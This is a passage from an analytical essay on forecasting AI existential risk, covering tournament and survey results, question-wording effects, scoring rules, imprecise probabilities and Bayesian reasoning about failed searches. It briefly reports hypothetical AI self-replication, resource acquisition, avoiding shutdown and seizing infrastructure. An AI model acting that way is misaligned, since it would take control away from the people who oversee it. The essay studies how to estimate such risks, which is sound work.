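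The median is the same whether a very low answer is zero or one in a trillion, so these answers barely affect it. Other averages give very different results. If we leave out the zeros and convert the remaining answers into yearly risks, the median is about 0.013%, the arithmetic mean 0.12% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The largest is 22 times the smallest, and we would need a reason to prefer one.

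The choice of participants matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a common topic in that movement, so some experts may have entered the field because they were already worried. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. If participants stayed close to 5% because they had just read it, their errors were correlated, which limits the value of pooling their forecasts.

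### Why the low forecasters gave low numbers

The main disagreements in the teams' summaries of their arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it had a plausible way of causing a catastrophe. The lack of a mechanism was therefore one reason for low forecasts, though the low forecasters also objected to particular mechanisms. Some argued that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that nobody had explained how an AI would manufacture enough deadly nanomachines.

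The low forecasters' most common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Others expected the great powers to use their armed forces, including submarines, against an AI that tried to seize mines and factories. Low forecasters also argued that people wouldn't put AI in charge of critical systems, that regulation would work, and that enthusiasts had predicted AGI too early in the past.

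The argument about remote populations is strong because it applies to many routes to extinction at once. It assumes that whatever kills people in cities won't also reach remote villages. It also doesn't show that the billions of people who live elsewhere would survive. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that, by 2100, AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is more than five times their figure for extinction.

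Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, but Karger thinks news during the tournament could explain some of the change. He described one kind of unproductive exchange, in which an expert would cite Ord's figures and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion.

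### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). Karger first thought the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked people on the internet.

The institute then questioned the same sample again in a different format. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction by 2100, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1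 in 30 million.

Reading about lightning could not have changed anyone's view of the world that much. Most likely, many respondents had no particular number in mind and turned a belief like "possible but very unlikely" into whatever number seemed to fit the question. A 2% chance looks small on a scale from 0 to 100% but very large next to a newborn's chance of becoming president. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

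The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The format alone probably has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", so someone with a given level of worry might pick a smaller number in the second format. But it is hard to believe that this accounts for a factor of 750,000. In later work, the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it, perhaps meaning that catastrophe was as unlikely as anything they could be shown.

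The respondents' second answer, 1 in 15 million, was probably too low, even if the percentages they gave first were far too high. Morris, in a post written with the institute, gives some support for thinking the percentages were inflated. People usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but overweight them when asked to think about them. Going by the fossil record, however, the chance of a mass extinction starting in any 78-year period is about 1 in 385,000. For the total risk of human extinction to be 1 in 15 million, humanity would have to survive about 39 out of 40 mass extinctions and face no other danger.

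The experiment doesn't show how much the format affects experts and superforecasters. When Karger spoke about it in September 2024, the institute had not yet repeated it with either group. Superforecasters have a lot of practice with odds, and most of the experts had thought about these risks before, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But a much smaller effect could still matter. A 38-fold drop would bring the superforecasters' 0.38% down to the threshold for near zero, and a 300-fold drop would do the same for the experts' 3%.

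Wording can affect experts' forecasts. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and asked others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every event in the survey, so the surveyors averaged the two sets of answers.

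In 2023 the institute promised to study the problem. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters give consistent answers about very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. By the time of Karger's interview, a large experiment was under way, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. In 2025 the institute still listed this work as coming soon, and it doesn't seem to have published the results since. Until it does, we can't tell whether the tournament's figures would be similar in a different format.

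### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could check by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

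If one event happens after a forecaster gave it a 2.3% chance, that doesn't show the forecaster is badly calibrated, because about one in 43 such events should happen. This result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of just under four. But the errors on AI all went the same way, and they have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

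This matters for the superforecasters' near-zero figure for 2030, which depended partly on slow progress. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. Suppose all of their one-in-a-million risk came from that 1%. They then implicitly gave AI a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction by 2030 if AGI arrived by then. Someone who keeps the 1 in 10,000 but gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance would put the risk at 1 in 20,000. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but it shows that someone could think the superforecasters were wrong about AI progress by a factor of 50 and still reach a near-zero probability for 2030. That person would have to trust the 1 in 10,000, however, which the short-run questions can't test.

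Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected clean-energy technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts forecast that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

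The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as the theory of pooling predicts. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. For any kind of catastrophe that had never happened, the same rule would also have given perfect forecasts until the first one occurred.

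The institute had hoped to use the short-run questions to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the long-run risks were all close to zero. Someone who wants to defer to the best forecasters therefore can't use these results to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

Older forecasts are slightly more informative. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. So expert knowledge can help people forecast decades ahead, at least where similar events have happened before.

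### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

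The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The remaining gap doesn't seem to be due to lack of time or misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' final figure is still 12 times the threshold for near zero, and many of them thought their own figure was worryingly high.

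Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They wanted a demonstration, while the concerned group was willing to rely on theory. This crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

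Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

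The two groups based these answers on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans reached their continents. Choosing a reference class was also a matter of judgement under the base-rate view, and eight weeks of discussion between careful people did not settle which one to use.

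Much of the disagreement was about timing, as the groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so we can't compare the figures directly with 0.12% and 20%. But a sceptic who answers 30% plainly thinks there is some way AI could do severe harm.

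### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth wave of questions, from May and June, which asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is still just a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

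*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when neither the slow nor the rapid scenario was assumed. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than they do. But even in the slow scenario, the estimate for 2030 is eight times the threshold for near zero.

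Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Most expected a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. They had fairly concrete mechanisms for harm on that scale, but disagreed about whether the harm could become a million times worse.

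Kestin and Soares (2026) report much higher figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

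These respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers had just spent part of an hour arguing for the danger. The survey also offered only seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%, and respondents could take the six higher ranges as a hint that a reasonable answer might be higher. The study is evidence that an hour of argument can change a newcomer's estimate, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

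Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, without the assumption about companies. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered it earlier gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, but letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate.

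The 241 forecasters are models that learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their judgements are unlikely to be independent, which makes their agreement less impressive. In the pooling formula, ρ is probably close to one, so 241 models may provide little more information than one.

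Models may do better if they have to research the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system in which several leading models search the web each week, read sources and forecast catastrophic risks. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how far this success carries over to less ordinary ones. The same doubt applied to human superforecasters in 2022, who had an excellent record on elections but none on extinction.

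### Better ways to ask

Comparing the risk with rare events whose probabilities we know could make these numbers more reliable. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

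The lightning example helped because Rodriguez could say how stings compared with it. It is much harder to say whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than a fatal lightning strike, and someone with no idea may just pick a number near the example. A list of examples should therefore range from a coin toss to odds of one in many millions. Researchers should also give different people different lists, so they can tell whether answers follow the lowest example, as several people's did in the institute's later work.

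Asking for a probability in two formats can expose the same problem in one person's answers. If someone first gives 2% and later fills in "1 in X" as 1 in 30 million, the interviewer can show them both answers and ask which they stand by. Lindley's urn makes the choice concrete, because 2% is the chance of drawing the only white ball from an urn of 50, and the second answer is the chance of drawing it from an urn of 30 million. People may then settle on a number in between or admit that they don't have one.

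*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a statistic in more than one format and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. For example, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 380 in 100,000 from AI and 4 in 100,000 from natural causes, which are easier to compare than 1 in 263 and 1 in 25,000. Comparing estimates can also reveal inconsistencies. If someone gives 4 in 100,000 for natural causes but 1 in 15 million for all causes, at least one number is wrong, because the risk from all causes can't be lower than the risk from natural causes alone.

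## The view that no number should be given

Someone who answers 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another may not have a number in mind. Some people think nobody has one for AI extinction, including the experts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% figure inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the lab may take it for something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

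### Past cases, theory and track record

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should ignore these probabilities. They think a government that restricts what people may do because of a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

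On this view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do. The second is to work from a theory of how the event would come about. The third is to offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust it because the forecaster's earlier judgements turned out well.

The first two can be combined, as they are for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Together, these give a probability for an impact of that size, even though nobody has ever seen one.

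Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither past events nor theory can support a probability of AI extinction. They say no past event is similar enough, and the outcome depends on technical progress and government decisions, which nobody can model the way they model an asteroid's path. Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories are a partial exception, because they give a formula for the probability of doom. But all four inputs are still matters of judgement, and different inputs produced answers from 0.01% to 65.6%.

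Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on forecasters' track records. They ask us to imagine a forecaster who has been excellent at predicting elections and now announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They think it is equally little evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction.

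### Whether the argument also rules out near zero

The three-part argument, if it is right, applies to an estimate of one in a million as much as to an estimate of 10%. Someone who accepts it should not call the risk negligible, since that is also a claim about its probability and needs the same support.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give an estimate, but they aren't entirely neutral. They list reasons why forecasters might guess too high. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They mention reasons why forecasters might guess too low only in a footnote, and say they find them less persuasive. They also remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist. That figure would be around 1 in 6,700, so they evidently have some idea of what a low probability would be.

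In a footnote, they defend the uneven treatment on the grounds that people use high estimates to argue for restricting AI, so the burden of proof falls on those estimates. This is a reasonable rule for deciding when a state may limit people's freedom, but a burden of proof isn't evidence of how probable the danger is.

They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. We can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with driving without a seat belt. But we know about seat belts from a great many crashes, and AI policy has no such record.

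Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. In one dispute, two skilled teams' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed by a factor of ten. The reply also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. This second objection seems right, because the lack of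 a precise model can't by itself justify ignoring extinction if it doesn't justify ignoring the harm to social trust.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Track records have a further weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows, but never reports anything below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts we would need to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

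It depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared penalty described earlier, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* the outcome. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

−ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

Lower penalties are better under both rules. The table shows what three different forecasts cost.

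| Forecast | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event | Brier penalty, no event | Brier penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Zero | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

G's habit affects the score only for the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the effect is very small. Averaged over all events, G's extra penalty is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck typically changes the penalty for a single forecast by about 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting such a small difference despite this variation would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect when a forecaster systematically overestimates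 tiny risks.

That conclusion is too strong, because much of the noise comes from giving F and G different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. We could even test G without F. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high.

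But few forecasters have a record of this kind. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments in which superforecasters became known asked about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Such a record hardly tests how well someone forecasts a 1% risk. Testing a forecast of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would require about 30,000 comparable events.

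The penalties are also very unequal. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses 0.01 almost every time. Saying zero instead loses nothing until the event happens, and then brings an infinite penalty that no later success can offset. The Brier score penalizes that error much less, because its maximum penalty is 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will sensibly report a figure from the high end of their range. More exactly, as they say in a footnote, both scoring rules reward reporting the average. Suppose someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1%. The middle value is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 0.34%. That average is the right answer for this person, since the one-in-three chance that the risk is 1% contributes 0.33% by itself, though Narayanan and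 Kapoor treat the incentive to report it as a possible distortion. The incentive also affects only people who expect to be scored, and the XPT's participants did not expect their own forecasts about 2100 to be scored.

### Deciding without a number

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, when they use words like "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions would increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is.

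She gives an example of what numbers add. One person puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both agree that they would worry more if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers contradict each other, though Hickman doesn't mention it. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, already gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the one in a million they started with. This supports her case, since nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely". Karger made the related point, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that policy debates about these risks already assume they are big enough to matter, but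 the people debating rarely state their starting probability.

A decision can also reveal something about a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a particular $100 billion disaster this year. If it weighs losses by their probability, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above

$10 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 10,000.

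Suppose one minister says the chance of disaster is zero, and another says that nobody can justify any number and that the government shouldn't spend money on the basis of an unjustified one. Neither buys the safeguard, so the second minister acts as if the chance were zero, and both lose the same $100 billion if the disaster comes.

This happens only because doing nothing was the default. A third minister might also refuse to give a number but insist on the safeguard until somebody proves there is no danger, which amounts to acting on a probability above 1 in 10,000. So when a minister declines to give a number, the decision depends on which option is the default.

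In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project gives a real case in which the default did harm. On 3 March 2020, Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely "even if they cannot exactly say why". Cowen leaned towards the growthers but wasn't sure. AI Futures Project argues that people should have acted on their best guess at the time instead of waiting for certainty. It concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. One pandemic can't show how often such warnings are right, but it does show that people who wait for a well-founded number may act too late.

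In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that would help whatever the probability of catastrophe turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. Where such policies are available, they are a good way to avoid needing a number. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend measures such as encouraging companies to release models openly, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether the benefits justify that risk depends on how likely such an AI is, so here they need at least a rough probability.

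### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

The statistician Nassim Taleb also distrusts single numbers, but he draws the opposite lesson about what to do. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasting the size of a pandemic with one figure makes no sense. Pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed", which means that the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls slowly, roughly as

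*x*^(−α),

where a smaller α means a fatter tail.

If α is 1, a pandemic that kills ten times as many people is only ten times rarer. Pandemics with about a million deaths then contribute as much to the long-run average as those with about ten million or a hundred million. The average depends heavily on the largest events, which a short record probably won't include. Taleb and colleagues put α for pandemics below 1, so the largest events matter even more. The average is then infinite in theory, though in practice the number of people alive limits it. Even with α at about 1.13, they say, it would take 10^14 observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

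They conclude that uncertainty is a reason for caution. A passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off while the plane is still on the ground, without first estimating the chance of a crash. When a danger can multiply and threaten everyone, they want evidence that it is harmless before people accept it. They dismiss forecasting tournaments as a "masquerade", because the probability that deaths will pass some level doesn't measure how far past it the toll might go.

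This complaint is weaker against forecasts of extinction, because extinction always means that everyone dies. But it is a serious problem for questions such as whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Two people could both answer 1% while one is thinking of a billion deaths and the other of extinction.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that precaution also requires probabilities. Taleb and colleagues concede that some claims of risk are frivolous and limit their rule to dangers that multiply through a whole system. But someone has to decide which stories about such dangers to take seriously. Otherwise, anyone who can invent a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The passenger who leaves the plane has likewise judged this pilot more likely to crash than most, or they would never fly.

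They add that better forecasts let policymakers be cautious with fewer false alarms. In their hypothetical example, an alarm based on ordinary forecasters' judgements catches 84% of real threats but also goes off for 67% of harmless ones. An alarm based on superforecasters' judgements catches the same share of real threats but goes off for 50% of harmless ones. They leave it to policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept. They also ask what a prudent president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

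Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their training methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how soon that happens. So they have a good case that people can't avoid judging small probabilities, but not that anyone judges them well.

### Giving a range

Someone who thinks a single number would be too precise, but that giving no number would be too vague, can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) offers an example. An evaluator can say that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of saying the chance is 40%.

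Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. In the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a person holds a set of probabilities and updates each one on new evidence. Suppose the set runs from 0.1% to 10%, and the person then observes something ten times more likely if there is no danger than if there is. The range becomes about 0.01% to 1.1%. Both ends are lower, but the top is still about a hundred times the bottom.

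Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to show where such a range might come from. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Going by the sides we have seen, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But it could be as low as 1 in 6, if no hidden side has a star, or as high as 4 in 6, if all three do. Lohn calls the low figure Belief, which measures the evidence for something, and the high figure Plausibility, which is the most that the evidence against it allows.

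The two figures can show how much evidence lies behind a single probability. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of the weight for catastrophe and 75% against. Another who says 25% might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% of the weight for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The evidence favours safety by three to one in both cases, so Lohn's formula gives 25% for each. But Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

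The die example also applies to catastrophes with no known mechanism. Finding no mechanism is like finding no star on the sides we have seen, which lowers Belief to zero. Plausibility falls only as we see more blank sides. If we have seen only three sides, all blank, the chance of a star is between zero and one half. For the whole range to be near zero, evidence of safety has to rule out more than 99.99% of the possibilities, and someone who says we know nothing about the danger can't have such evidence.

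Lohn admits that giving figures for Belief and Plausibility is also an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Different ways of combining experts' answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. When experts disagree, Belief and Plausibility may not be limits on the probability.

### What a range costs

A range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty may not help anyone decide. Suppose the minister with the $10 million safeguard thinks the chance of disaster lies between one in a million and 5%. The safeguard is worth buying above 1 in 10,000, so it is worth buying at the top of the range but not at the bottom. A safeguard costing $10,000 would be worth buying even at one in a million, and one costing $10 billion wouldn't be worth buying even at 5%. The minister can use the range to decide those two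 cases, but not the many in between. The minister could act on the highest figure, but that brings back the problem of frightening stories. The philosopher Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities in a doctoral thesis, reaches largely negative conclusions about how to use them for climate decisions, and says that choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

Using a range of probabilities can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. A friend offers a bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, then a second bet that pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so the person may refuse each one, even though taking both would guarantee a $5 profit. The philosopher Adam Elga uses bets like these to argue that a rational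 person's probabilities must be exact. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established this. A person could also secure the profit by considering the two bets together, but governments often face their choices one at a time.

A very wide range may also never get narrower. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem for people who include every probability their evidence allows. Suppose we know so little that we include everything between 0 and 1, and we then make an observation that cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 1,000. Someone who started at even odds drops to about 1 in 1,000. But every probability between 0 and 1 can still be reached from some other starting point, so the range stays the same. To learn anything, we have to exclude the most extreme starting points, and that takes the kind of judgement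 about probability that we used the range to avoid.

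## How much a failed search for a mechanism shows

Vallinder's problem disappears if we start from a single prior. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a new technology offers a route to catastrophe, and specialists look for one and find nothing. People who demand a mechanism would call the risk close to zero, while people who rely on general reasons for concern would hardly change their minds. Either reaction could be right, depending on how likely the specialists were to find a route if there was one.

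### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Let *p* be the prior probability that a route exists and *d* the search's detection power. To keep things simple, assume that the searchers never report a route that isn't real. They can then find nothing in two ways. Either a route exists and they miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no route, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a route exists even though nobody found it is

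*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The table shows what happens to a prior of 5%.

| Detection power | Chance that a route exists after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% (1 in 39) |
| 90% | 0.52% (1 in 191) |
| 99% | 0.05% (1 in 1,900) |
| 99.81% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 99.998% | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) |

Using odds makes it easier to see why the last rows require such a high detection power. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. To get from 5% to one in a million, the searchers can miss no more than about one route in 53,000. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a detection power of only 99% to reach one in a million.

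If five independent teams each have a detection power of 90%, all five will miss a route only once in 100,000 times, so finding nothing lowers a starting probability of 5% to about 1 in 1.9 million. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. If nobody in the field could spot 5% of the possible routes, extra teams can't raise the combined detection power above 95%, and the probability never falls below 0.26%.

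All these figures are for the existence of a route, and a route can exist without anyone taking it. To get the probability of catastrophe, we multiply by *q*, the chance that the catastrophe happens in the period if a route exists. If *q* is 1 in 100, a failed search with 50% detection power leaves a risk of about 1 in 3,900, and one with 99% leaves about 1 in 190,000, which is near zero. If *q* is below 1 in 500, the risk was already near zero before anyone searched. So a person who says the risk is negligible because nobody has found a mechanism may be relying on a small *q* or a small prior, and they need a separate reason for either.

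### Timetables and ghosts

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, disagree with textbooks that call this a fallacy. They think the textbook examples are ordinary inductive arguments that happen to be weak. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The drug argument can be a good one if people have run proper tests.

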